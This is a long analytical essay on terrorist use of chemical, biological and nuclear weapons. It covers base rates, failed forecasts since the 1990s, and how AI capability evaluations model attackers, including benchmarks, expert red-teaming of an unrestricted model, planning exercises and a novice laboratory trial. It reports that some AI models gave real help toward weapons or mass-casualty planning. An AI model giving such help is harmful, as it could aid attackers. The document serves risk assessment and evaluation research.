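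Five deaths are also a poor measure of what the sender could have done. The letters to the senators announced that they contained anthrax, and the letters to the news organisations told the reader to take penicillin, which suggests that the sender was not trying to kill as many people as possible. Leaving this case out makes the record look more reassuring than it is. Leitenberg, who thinks the overall danger from terrorists with such weapons is very low, calls it the "one outstanding exception" and complains that few analysts include it when they discuss terrorism.

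### What counts as an attempt?

Case studies can show how attackers fail, but researchers need a base rate to estimate how often they fail. A base rate is how often an event has happened in a defined population over a defined period, and it depends heavily on the definitions used.

Two databases at the University of Maryland have different criteria for what to include. The Global Terrorism Database, the source of the earlier count of 38 biological events, covers attacks that people carried out or at least set in motion. The Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-state Actors database (POICN) also includes plots, attempts to obtain a substance, and possession without use. It held 107 biological incidents after its 2017 update. In about 17% of them, the perpetrator had a private motive, such as a personal grudge or a delusion. W. Seth Carus's older case list, *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*,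 begins in 1900 and stops just before the anthrax letters. It covers ordinary criminals as well as terrorists, and separates confirmed possession or use from threats and hoaxes. A count that includes every plot and threat will therefore look more alarming than one limited to successful attacks by organised groups.

All of these counts end before capable AI models became available. News reports describe later cases, such as the 2025 arrest in the Indian state of Gujarat of a doctor with links to Islamic State's Afghan branch, who had material for making the poison ricin. But a handful of reported arrests is not enough to estimate a base rate.

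Counts of Islamic State's chemical attacks vary widely, even though the programme is well studied. Strack counted at least 76 from local news and social media, many of them unverified. Binder and colleagues put the number at possibly 37 and consider most of the available data unreliable, especially for chlorine. The UN team counted at least 13 attacks in Iraq and had unconfirmed reports of 35 more.

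The casualty figures vary just as much. Binder and colleagues found reasonable support for one death and 39 injuries from mustard across the whole campaign, but UNITAD later reported two deaths and thousands of people seeking treatment after the Taza Khurmatu attack alone. Leitenberg suspects that both the Syrian government and Islamic State inflated the number of attacks. The Syrian government had an obvious motive, because it was using chlorine itself and blaming insurgents. His suspicion is less plausible for Islamic State, because its own magazines never mentioned the weapons.

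Confirming even one chemical attack can take years. More than eight years after the attack on the Syrian town of Marea on 1 September 2015, the OPCW (2024), which oversees the international ban on chemical weapons, found reasonable grounds to believe that Islamic State had fired mustard gas at the town. Eleven people had symptoms, according to the Arms Control Association's *Islamic State Group Blamed for Chemical Attack in Syria*.

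Other plots never reach a database. UNITAD says that Iraqi authorities may have stopped four attempts to use chemical weapons in Baghdad in the summer of 2016. Researchers can count such plots only if somebody discloses them, and governments often have reasons not to. Researchers also cannot count plans that a few people discuss briefly and then drop.

Because failures are easier to miss than successes, databases tend to overstate attackers' success rate. Suppose 100 groups try to make a weapon and five succeed. If researchers hear about all five successes but only a fifth of the 95 failures, they will record 24 attempts and a success rate of 21%, about four times the true rate. The missing failures also make attempts look rarer than they are. The two errors cancel out if an analyst multiplies the recorded attempts by the recorded success rate, but not if the analyst takes either number from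 another source.

Biological attacks can complicate this because a successful one may look like a natural outbreak. If the Rajneeshees had not quarrelled, the medical literature might still list their poisoning as an outbreak caused by poor kitchen hygiene.

The word "attempt" also covers a variety of acts. None of the 107 biological incidents killed 100 people. If all of them had been equally serious attempts to do so, this would be strong evidence that such attacks are difficult, since even a 3% chance of success each time would probably have produced at least one. But many involved crude poisons and a few intended victims. If only five were serious attempts at mass killing (an invented number), five failures would be unsurprising even if each attempt had a 40% chance of success. All five would fail about 8% of the time.

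### What thirty-one quiet years can rule out

No terrorist has killed 100 people with a CBRN weapon in the 31 years since the Tokyo subway attack of 1995. If the threshold were 1,000 people harmed instead of 100 killed, the Taza Khurmatu attack might well meet it.

If the chance of such an attack is the same every year, and one year does not affect the next, then

P(no attack in *n* years) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

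where *p* is the yearly risk. The table gives the results for 31 years, and for two years, which will matter shortly.

| Yearly risk | Chance of no attack in 31 years | Chance of no attack in 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 95% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 73% | 98% |
| 5% | 20% | 90% |
| 10% | 4% | 81% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 64% |

The quiet years are good evidence against the highest risks. At 20% a year there would have been only about one chance in a thousand of getting through the period without an attack. Statisticians often draw the line at the risk for which the observed silence would have had a 5% chance, and call this the 95% upper bound. Here it is about 9% a year. (A handy shortcut is to divide three by the number of years, which gives nearly 10%.)

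The record is much weaker evidence about risks below that line. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* provides the first two risks in the table, which are estimates for a narrower event, an epidemic started by a lone attacker. The estimate with a great deal of AI help is about seven times the estimate without any, but 31 years without an event would be likely under either. Rejecting a 1% yearly risk by the 95% standard would take about 300 years without an event.

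The absence of attacks should still lower people's estimates of the risk somewhat. Someone who in 1995 thought yearly risks of 0.15%, 1% and 5% equally likely would have had an average estimate of about 2%. After 31 years without an attack, Bayes' rule cuts the probability of the 5% figure from a third to about 11%, and the average falls by half, to 1%. Someone who began with much higher or lower numbers would still disagree with this person today, though.

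Extending the period back to 1970 gives 56 years without such an attack and lowers the upper bound to about 5%. But most of the added years come from a time when the best-known terrorist groups were holding back, and their restraint is poor evidence of what a sect like Aum would do.

AI models make the same problem worse. If a new tool raises the yearly risk, only the years since people got it can show the higher rate. In a 2025 statement quoted in the GovAI report, OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Even if the relevant period is as long as two years, the absence of an attack in that time leaves an upper bound of 78% on the yearly risk. Nobody thinks the risk is anywhere near that high, but the reasons for thinking so have to come from other evidence.

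Groups also need time to get from acquiring a tool to using a weapon. Islamic State took about a year after capturing Mosul to fire mustard agent, even though it did not have to hide its laboratories. A group that secretly began a harder project when the first capable AI models appeared might still be working on it, or might have given up without anyone hearing about it.

Data from the older years is still decent evidence of how few groups make a sustained attempt, and of how often quarrels, arrests and bad appointments end one, because AI models change these factors least. It is much weaker evidence of how far a group could get with technical advice that nobody could give it at the time.

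## How have warnings of imminent WMD terrorism turned out since the 1990s?

Terrorists have not caused the nuclear, biological or radiological disasters that American officials and experts have warned about since the 1990s. Several of the warnings came with deadlines, all of which have passed. People who doubt the current alarm about AI can fairly point to this record. But the warnings are hard to score because few forecasters said exactly what would happen, how likely it was and by when.

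### What the forecasters predicted

Official warnings in the late 1990s often focused on how much damage an attack would do. In 1997 William Cohen, the US defence secretary, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington, but he did not say how likely such an attack was. President Bill Clinton came closer to a forecast in January 1999, when he told the New York Times that terrorists were highly likely to launch or threaten a germ or chemical attack on American soil within a few years.

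In his 2004 book *Nuclear Terrorism*, Harvard political scientist Graham Allison judged that, on the current path, a nuclear terrorist attack on the United States within ten years was more likely than not.

The following year Senator Richard Lugar, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, published *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005). He had sent questions to 132 specialists in arms control and national security, and 85 replied, including Cohen and Allison. The respondents estimated the chance of four kinds of attack over the next five and ten years. Lugar cautioned that the survey was not a scientific poll and that the four risks were not independent, so no simple formula could combine them. He still suggested a combined risk of as much as 70% over ten years.

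In December 2008 the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, which Congress had set up, published *World at Risk*. The report warned that unless the world acted decisively and with great urgency, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction (WMD, a looser name for CBRN weapons) somewhere in the world by the end of 2013.

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, bet that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event that began by the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident as harmful as an attack. The psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side of the bet in 2017, for $400.

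| Warning | Event | Probability | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton, 1999 | Germ or chemical attack in the US, or the threat of one | "Highly likely" | A few years | Happened, but too vague to score |
| Allison, 2004 | Terrorist nuclear attack on the US | Over 50%, on the current path | 2014 | Did not happen |
| Survey of specialists, 2005 | Nuclear explosion in an attack anywhere | Average 29.2%, median 20% | 2015 | Did not happen |
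| Same survey | Major biological terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" | Average 32.6%, median 20% | 2015 | Did not happen |
| Same survey | Major chemical terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" | Average 30.5%, median 15% | 2015 | Too vague to score |
| Same survey | Dirty bomb affecting a major portion of a city | Average 39.8%, median 40% | 2015 | Did not happen |
| Commission, 2008 | WMD used in a terrorist attack anywhere | Over 50%, unless the world acted | End of 2013 | Depends on the definition of WMD |
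| Rees, 2017 bet | A million casualties from bioterror or bioerror | None stated | Starting by end of 2020 | Rees lost on an agreed test |

### Why the score depends on definitions

Clinton's warning came true less than three years later, when the anthrax letters arrived. But he had warned of threats as well as attacks, so even a hoax would have fulfilled the warning. That it came true is therefore weak evidence that he had judged the larger danger well.

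The commission's forecast is harder to judge. In April 2013, eight months before the forecast's deadline, an American posted letters containing the poison ricin to President Obama and a senator. Nobody was seriously hurt. The forecast was right if any poison sent to any political target counts, but wrong if a weapon of mass destruction has to cause mass casualties. The deadline matters too. Al-Qaeda in Iraq had stopped adding chlorine to its bombs the year before the commission reported, and Islamic State began its chemical attacks the year after the deadline. A 2015 deadline would have covered many more attacks, though very few confirmed deaths.

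Allison, who was also a commissioner, interpreted the forecast more strictly. In the Belfer Center's *Testimony to the House Armed Services Committee*, he presented it as an estimate of how likely a "successful terrorist nuclear or biological attack" was in the next five years. Few people would describe the ricin letters that way, so the forecast failed on Allison's reading.

The commission's defenders could also point to the word "unless" and argue that perhaps the world did act decisively. The commissioners evidently didn't think so at first, because they repeated the sentence in a progress report, *The Clock Is Ticking*, and again in January 2010, with the same deadline each time. The Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) called the assessment unanimous, although the Arms Control Association had reported that one member, Henry Sokolski, criticised the prediction.

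Lugar's question about chemical weapons is similarly hard to score because he asked about a "major" attack with "numerous fatalities" but gave no number. Al-Qaeda in Iraq's chlorine truck bombs killed people with their explosives rather than the chlorine, so a scorer would have to decide whether those attacks count.

Even a well-defined forecast is hard to fault if the forecaster gave the event less than an even chance. Someone who gives a dirty-bomb attack a 25% chance expects that it probably won't happen. A blogger at Arms Control Wonk (2009) was therefore wrong to write, four years after Lugar's survey, that 2010 would have to be a very gruesome year for the five-year estimates to be valid. The record contradicts only the respondents who were certain, such as the four who put the ten-year risk of a nuclear attack at 100%.

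### How Rees and Pinker settled their bet

COVID-19 did far more harm than the bet required, so the result depended on where the virus came from. Natural pandemics did not count, but a leak from a laboratory in Wuhan would have counted as bioerror and made Rees the winner. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had passed to people from animals, which favoured Pinker. Rees explains in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021) that the two men still agreed to wait because they could not dismiss the possibility of a leak.

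According to the science writer Matt Ridley, Rees and Pinker agreed on a test in 2022. Rees would win if at least two of 11 listed public health agencies said by the end of 2024 that the virus had more likely than not come from a laboratory. The test came from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020). The site resolved the question as "No", so Pinker won.

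Ridley objected that these agencies were never going to give odds in either direction, and that Rees had been right. Pinker told Ridley that he put the chance of a leak at 60%, so he thought Rees probably deserved to win the bet. In his letter *Betting men* (Pinker, 2024), he accepted that winning the bet did not resolve the scientific question. Members of the World Health Organization's advisory group have since written, in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*, that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin.

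The bet is more informative about terrorism, because neither man blames the pandemic on terrorists. Rees had also predicted that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. Either he was wrong about how fast that ability would spread, or hardly anyone who had it wanted to use it. Pinker had bet partly on how few people both want senseless destruction and have the skill to engineer a dangerous microbe.

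### Three failed forecasts are not three separate mistakes

Suppose three forecasters each give a different event a 50% chance of happening, and the events are independent. If the forecasts are right, the chance that none of the events happens is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If none happened, that would be moderately good evidence that the forecasters had overestimated the danger.

The forecasts of 2004, 2005 and 2008 were not independent, because Allison made the first, answered Lugar's survey for the second and sat on the commission that made the third. The commission's five-year period also fell entirely within the ten-year periods covered by the other two. A terrorist nuclear attack on an American city in 2010, for example, would have fulfilled all three predictions.

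The forecasters probably shared a premise as well, that groups such as al-Qaeda were close to having a usable weapon. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the premise has a 60% chance of being true. If it is true, each predicted attack has an 80% chance of happening, and if it is false, each has a 5% chance. Each forecast still works out at 50%, because 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.5. But if the attacks are otherwise independent, then

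P(all three fail) = 0.6 × 0.2³ + 0.4 × 0.95³ ≈ 35%

This is nearly three times the earlier figure, and about what one would expect from one and a half independent forecasts. The failures still reduce the probability of the shared premise from 60% to about 1%. In this example, they are therefore strong evidence against one widely held belief about terrorists, but much weaker evidence about the judgement of each person who held it.

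Lugar's combined figure of a 70% risk of any WMD attack also implied a 30% chance of a decade without one.

### Why the warnings ran so high

In 1999, Zanders attributed the alarm partly to governments judging the threat by their own weaknesses, which they knew much better than they knew their enemies. Officials could see that they had poor detectors and unprepared emergency services, but they could only guess who might attack. He also blamed the term "weapons of mass destruction", which groups chemical weapons, the most plausible choice for terrorists, with nuclear weapons, the most destructive. He argued that this led people to overestimate how destructive a chemical attack would be and how likely a nuclear one was.

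Leitenberg found the same gap in later official assessments. The analysts ran millions of simulations of how a biological agent would spread, but they assumed that the attacker already had a high-quality product and never discussed who could have made it. He describes the government and private exercises of 1998 to 2005 as ranging from "very highly exaggerated to hysterical". He is equally critical of the scenarios that Richard Danzig, who later led the study of Aum Shinrikyo, proposed to the Department of Homeland Security in 2003. Leitenberg thinks that apprehension after the attacks of 2001 led to more apprehension.

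Experts also had something to gain from raising alarm. In a 2005 column responding to the Lugar survey, Carl Bialik of the Wall Street Journal argued that arms experts have a natural bias towards overstating risk, because a greater risk makes their expertise more valuable (cited in Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024, *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*). Politicians who commission such surveys usually want to raise awareness, and alarming results help. Lugar had co-founded an American programme to secure former Soviet weapons, and none of his respondents thought their country was spending too much on such work. This is a reason to ask how the respondents arrived at their numbers, though it doesn't show that any of them exaggerated.

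The commission could not give a good answer to that question. The Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* criticizes the commission for never explaining its forecast in more than 100 pages, beyond saying that it had talked to many experts. ASIS International's *Nuclear Threat* (2009) reports that several other experts, speaking at a counterterrorism conference, questioned whether the risk was so high.

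The numbers became more frightening as people repeated them. Lugar's 70% covered all four kinds of WMD attack, but one headline that Baxter and colleagues found reported it as a 70% chance of nuclear terrorism. A homeland security blog reported his respondents' 30% to 40% chances of an attack as a 30% to 40% *increase* in its likelihood.

The political scientist John Mueller argues that people who warn of nuclear terrorism overlook how many things have to go right for the terrorists. He lists about 20 obstacles and points out that even with a 50% chance of overcoming each one, a group would succeed less than once in a million attempts. This is a useful corrective, but he treats the obstacles as independent. A group that has overcome the first ten is probably unusually competent or well connected, so its chance of overcoming the eleventh should be better than average.

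In 2011 the biosecurity scholar Gregory Koblentz sorted experts on CBRN terrorism into optimists, pessimists and pragmatists. Broadly, optimists think a mass-casualty attack is very unlikely because terrorists lack the ability or the desire to carry one out. Pessimists think that both are growing and that a catastrophe will eventually happen. Pragmatists consider a catastrophe improbable but serious enough to prepare for. Attacks since then have been crude and none has caused a catastrophe, which fits the optimists' and pragmatists' views better. But pessimists who never said when a catastrophe would happen can still attribute its absence to luck.

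### Iraq and the cost of being wrong

The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 partly because its leaders feared that Saddam Hussein would give weapons of mass destruction to al-Qaeda. The anthrax letters had frightened them, and so had the CIA's discovery that Osama bin Laden had met a Pakistani nuclear scientist. Iraq turned out to have no such weapons. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians and more than 4,400 American service members.

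Peter Bergen, a journalist who has long written about al-Qaeda, notes that the invasion of Iraq produced, on a small scale, the partnership it was supposed to prevent. Some of Saddam's former officials allied with al-Qaeda in Iraq, which then attacked people with chlorine.

Iraq is only partly a case of a failed terrorism forecast. The Bush administration was wrong about Iraq's arsenal, which was a separate question from what terrorists would do with it. But fear of the arsenal and fear of terrorists reinforced each other, and the prospect of a nuclear or biological September 11 made even a small chance of one seem to justify a war. The forecasts of 2004, 2005 and 2008 all came after the invasion, so the mistake evidently did not make experts much more cautious in their predictions about terrorists.

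Overestimates cause other problems. Governments may spend money on the wrong defences, and their warnings may give terrorists ideas, as al-Zawahiri's memo about biological weapons suggests. Even ordinary disagreement among experts can be expensive. Most of Lugar's respondents put the ten-year risk of a nuclear attack between 10% and 50%. Baxter and colleagues quote Edieal Pinker, who modelled terror warnings, as pointing out that the top of that range would justify five times as much defensive spending as the bottom.

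### What defenders of the warnings can say

People may have prevented the attacks by heeding the warnings. By 2005 the programme Lugar co-founded had helped destroy 6,624 nuclear warheads and remove all nuclear weapons from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. It was also paying tens of thousands of former weapons scientists to do peaceful work. Leitenberg knows of no case in which people or materials from the Soviet biological programme reached terrorists, as one would expect if Lugar's programme had worked.

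One would also expect no attacks if few terrorists had been looking for these weapons. About ten years before Leitenberg wrote his 2018 review, two American officials told him privately that several terrorist groups were interested in biological weapons, but no such groups had appeared by the time he wrote. The prevention argument also has a timing problem. Lugar's respondents knew about the programme when they made their estimates, and many recommended expanding it. Their estimates should already have accounted for its existing work, so prevention could explain the absence of attacks only if it worked better than they expected.

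A missed deadline does not refute a low estimate of yearly risk. Lugar's median respondent gave a nuclear attack a 20% chance over ten years, or about 2% a year. At that rate, the chance of no attack since 2005 is still over 60%. The commission's forecast is harder to defend if it meant a mass-casualty attack. A 50% chance over five years is about 13% a year, and at that rate the chance of no such attack from December 2008 to today would be only about 8%. Forecasters who said "more likely than not" have therefore lost a good deal of credibility, far more than those who warned of a modest risk.

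September 11 is the best argument against complacency. In the spring and summer of 2001, the CIA repeatedly warned that al-Qaeda was planning a major attack, but senior officials were preoccupied with hostile states and discounted the warnings. Bergen cites the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". After the attack, the same administration overestimated the threat from Iraq. The hijackers used familiar methods, however, so their success is a reason to take ambitious terrorists seriously but little reason to expect a biological attack.

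### Bergen's case that this time is different

In September 2026 Bergen reviewed this history of hype and still concluded that terrorists would probably become able to create pathogens in ways that earlier militants could not. He does not seem alarmist, since he also points out that a gunman with no training from a terrorist group killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub in 2016, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters killed. He thinks earlier terrorists failed to build true weapons of mass destruction because the barriers were so high, and that AI and synthetic biology may lower those barriers.

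One of his reasons is that many terrorists are well educated, often in engineering. That was just as true of the militants of the 1990s and 2000s, whose failures he describes, so it cannot explain a change. Their education would matter more if an AI model let an engineer do some of a biologist's work, but he needs to show that it does.

Bergen also cites an experiment, announced in August 2026, in which Stanford University scientists used AI to design 16 new viruses and then made them. The viruses infect bacteria and are not dangerous to people. The experiment is strong evidence of what trained scientists with a good laboratory can now do. But Bergen himself says such work is still highly complex and needs special laboratories, so it is much weaker evidence about terrorists, who have neither the training nor the laboratories.

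In a more relevant test, the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 AI models about these weapons and judged that about a third gave real help with making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack. If that judgement is right, more people can now get such help than in 2005. But the non-profit assessed only the answers, and nobody tried to carry out a plot with them.

Bergen emphasizes who is giving the warnings. Before the Iraq war they came from politicians, and now they come from the heads of AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who warned in June 2026 that some AI systems do better than virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures. These executives know their own products, but their motives are mixed, because warning that a model is powerful advertises it as well as inviting regulation. Bialik's remark about arms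 experts applies to them too. They are also experts on AI rather than terrorism. Even among Lugar's respondents, who knew a great deal about weapons and security policy, many greatly overestimated what terrorists would do.

Unlike the 2008 commission, Bergen gives a reason to expect the danger to rise. That reason fits at least one important case, Islamic State, which lacked expertise rather than money or staff. But Rees also gave a reason. He expected advances in biotechnology to put catastrophe within reach of huge numbers of people by 2020, and no terrorist came close to using it that way. Rees may have been wrong only about the timing, because AI might yet make biotechnology usable by people without years of training.

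Bergen gives no probability, deadline or number of deaths, so his warning will be as hard to score as Clinton's. A checkable version could give the probability that attackers without professional training in biology will kill at least 100 people with a biological weapon by the end of 2031. One reader persuaded by his article could easily put that probability at 1% and another at 20%.

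## Which attackers do AI capability tests represent?

Tests of AI models can quantify the risk Bergen warned about only if they resemble an attempted attack by someone who might really try one. Every capability evaluation involves assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, equipment and time, whether or not the evaluators write them down.

### Question benchmarks

In a question benchmark, experts write the questions and the model answers them, so the score represents a user who could have asked an expert's question and recognised a good answer. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on the Virology Capabilities Test, leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took and the latest models score 55% to 61% on their own, but novices using models scored only 28%. Those novices used weaker models from 2025, but the leading model in the original 2025 study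 still scored 43.8%, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026). The novices probably got much less out of the models than they could have.

Test questions also tend to be tidier than laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in November 2026, notes that real work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Existing benchmarks often use images that scientists selected for publication. An amateur whose experiment failed would first have to work out what to ask about.

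Applied benchmarks are closer to real research than quizzes are. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, on work that requires both biology and programming. The leading models match or beat human experts. One OpenAI model also wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA. This is better evidence of practical ability than a quiz score, but the researchers supplied the robot, the materials and a lawful place to work.

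A model's test score can change even when its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) stay the same. In October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for organisations it has approved. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model, but refuses fewer questions. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and got 63.3% right, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and got 78.3% right.

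OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, to estimate the ability that safety training may hide. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0% by this method, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of "High" capability. *ABC-Bench* leaves out refused questions, so percentages from the two tests aren't directly comparable. OpenAI says that its tests measure specific abilities and are not a full examination of a model's capacity for biological harm.

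### Experts in the attacker's place

Expert red-teaming puts a person in the attacker's place, but usually a highly qualified one. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes an example from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra. (A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and safeguards.) Two leading experts in pandemic science gave short, open-ended prompts to a version of the model without its usual restrictions, to simulate a non-specialist adversary looking for dangerous ideas. They found the model weak at combining known biological concepts into new threats.

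The experts could imitate a novice's questions, but they still judged the answers as experts. That makes sense for a safety test, because they could recognise a dangerous idea that a novice would miss. But finding one would not have shown that a novice could pick it out from the bad ideas around it.

The same card describes a test by Sequitur Research in which the model worked without a human attacker. Once started, it ran a simulated laboratory on its own and tried to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, which would take weeks in real life. The simulation assumed a well-resourced, advanced facility. Hardly any terrorist group has had one, and Islamic State got its university laboratories by capturing a city. OpenAI has not yet decided what result on this test would be worrying.

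### Planning exercises

In a planning exercise, volunteers write an attack plan and judges assess it. In the best-known one, a 2024 RAND study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, some teams had an AI model and the internet, while others had only the internet. The plans written with the model were not significantly better. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists an exercise that appears to be this one, with 15 teams and a p-value of 0.64, meaning that if the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 64% of the time. With so few teams, the exercise could have detected only a very large effect, and the models tested are now long out of date.

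According to Chan and colleagues, an OpenAI study of GPT-4 with 100 participants also found at most a mild improvement, which was not statistically significant. Improvements were larger with later models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists a controlled trial with uplift ratios of 2.53 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, though without a significance test.

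The teams in a planning exercise represent a terrorist group working under the best conditions. They don't have to buy anything or worry that a teammate is an informer, and their plan can't fail because nobody carries it out. Iraq's al-Abud network might have done well in such an exercise, because its chemists' incompetence showed only when they had to make something.

Developers still use planning studies. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small one in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Evaluators compared an early version of Reflection's Beam model with Kimi K3, a rival model, and scored the plans on 14 elements that a workable protocol should contain. Because the sample was small and included a significant outlier, Reflection says it can conclude only that neither model offers novices material uplift. The study doesn't support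 that conclusion, because a sample too small to detect uplift can't rule it out either. Comparing two models also doesn't show how much either adds to an internet search.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous questions.

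The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their tasks modelled building a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

This result is surprising because novices with models had been about four times as accurate on computer-based biosecurity tasks as novices without them. But too few people in either group finished for the result to show that the models were safe. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. If the models had doubled the odds of finishing, about 12% of the people with models would have finished, or nine or ten people instead of five. The researchers calculated that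 a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting such an effect.

Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all the tasks. They estimated that access to models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. If their statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true multiplier lies between 0.74, a fall of about a quarter, and 2.62. They put the probability of some benefit at about 85%. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This analysis deserves somewhat less trust than the main one because the researchers turned to it after seeing how few people finished.

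The participants represent a student working alone in a laboratory that somebody else has built and stocked. They didn't have to acquire restricted materials or set up equipment, and they did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. They earned an hourly wage, with a bonus for completing the study, and had no reason to fear the police. Twenty-five of them left early or missed too many sessions. In a conspiracy, people who lost interest would still know what the others were doing.

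In other ways, the trial was harder than a real plot. Participants could not ask anyone for help or study the subject at home, and they had only 156 hours in the laboratory, while Aum's biologists had five years. The trial is therefore neither a best case nor a worst case for an attacker, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case.

### Did the models fail, or the novices?

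The models in the trial gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, told Hindustan Times that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Some people took the trial as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge a chatbot can't supply, but the bad advice is another possible explanation for the result.

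Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND. They looked at a step in the DNA task that participants could do entirely on a computer, choosing the right pieces from a set. The original trial had counted 56 of the 60 people with models who reached this step as choosing correctly, but many had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right. By their final attempt, 27 were using the wrong pieces and another four were using the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did.

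About 41% of the 29 people who had the right pieces and method completed the task, compared with 20% of everyone who got that far. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that wrong advice explains part of the poor result. They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. This is a good reason not to apply the trial's estimate to current models, but it doesn't show how much better novices would do with them, because the 29 who chose correctly were probably more able or more careful than the rest, and 17 of them still failed.

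SecureBio's Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, writing with colleagues in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), argue that inexperience is a poor safeguard because the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, which might also make it hard for them to remember what beginners find difficult. The trial gives their argument some support, because 55% of participants without AI models kept cells growing, a task at which experts had expected most novices to fail. But fewer than 7% of the same group finished the core sequence.

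No published trial of this size appears to have tested novices in a laboratory with 2026 models. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. For now, the best laboratory evidence about novices comes from models that developers have since replaced several times.

### How developers describe the attacker

AI developers describe the attackers they are worried about in their safety frameworks, some more precisely than others. Zhang collected these descriptions in April 2026. The table shows how three leading companies described people who might use CBRN weapons.

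| Framework | Less capable attacker | More capable attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.1 | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as undergraduate science degrees | "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", for novel weapons |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2.0 | "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | "an expert" |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | "low to medium resourced actors" | None described |

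Anthropic and OpenAI define their less capable attacker by education, while Google DeepMind defines its attacker by resources. A biology student with no money and a rich sect with no scientists would therefore rank differently depending on the framework. Aum Shinrikyo is hard to place under any of them because it had millions of dollars and its scientists had good degrees but little experience. Zhang argues that when two companies make different assumptions about the attacker, their results can't be compared, even if they appear to measure the same risk.

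The descriptions also leave out most of what terrorism scholars study, such as whether the attacker can keep a secret, recover from failure or control a group. *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) found that none of the three frameworks treats terrorism as a separate risk, although OpenAI's framework lists terrorists among possible CBRN attackers. Heath runs a start-up that works on AI testing and has a commercial interest in more testing, but anyone can check his claim against the published documents.

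A test result is easier to interpret if we know which attacker the developer had in mind. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treats all three models in that family as High in biological and chemical risk, the level that OpenAI's framework associates with novices. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reached the same verdict on the GPT-6.2 models in November. He doubts that those models deserve the top biological rating, "Critical", but isn't confident about it.

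According to Zhang, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. A state, unlike a terrorist group, can protect its scientists from the police, so the finding is weak evidence of what a terrorist group could do with the same model.

### One score and three attackers

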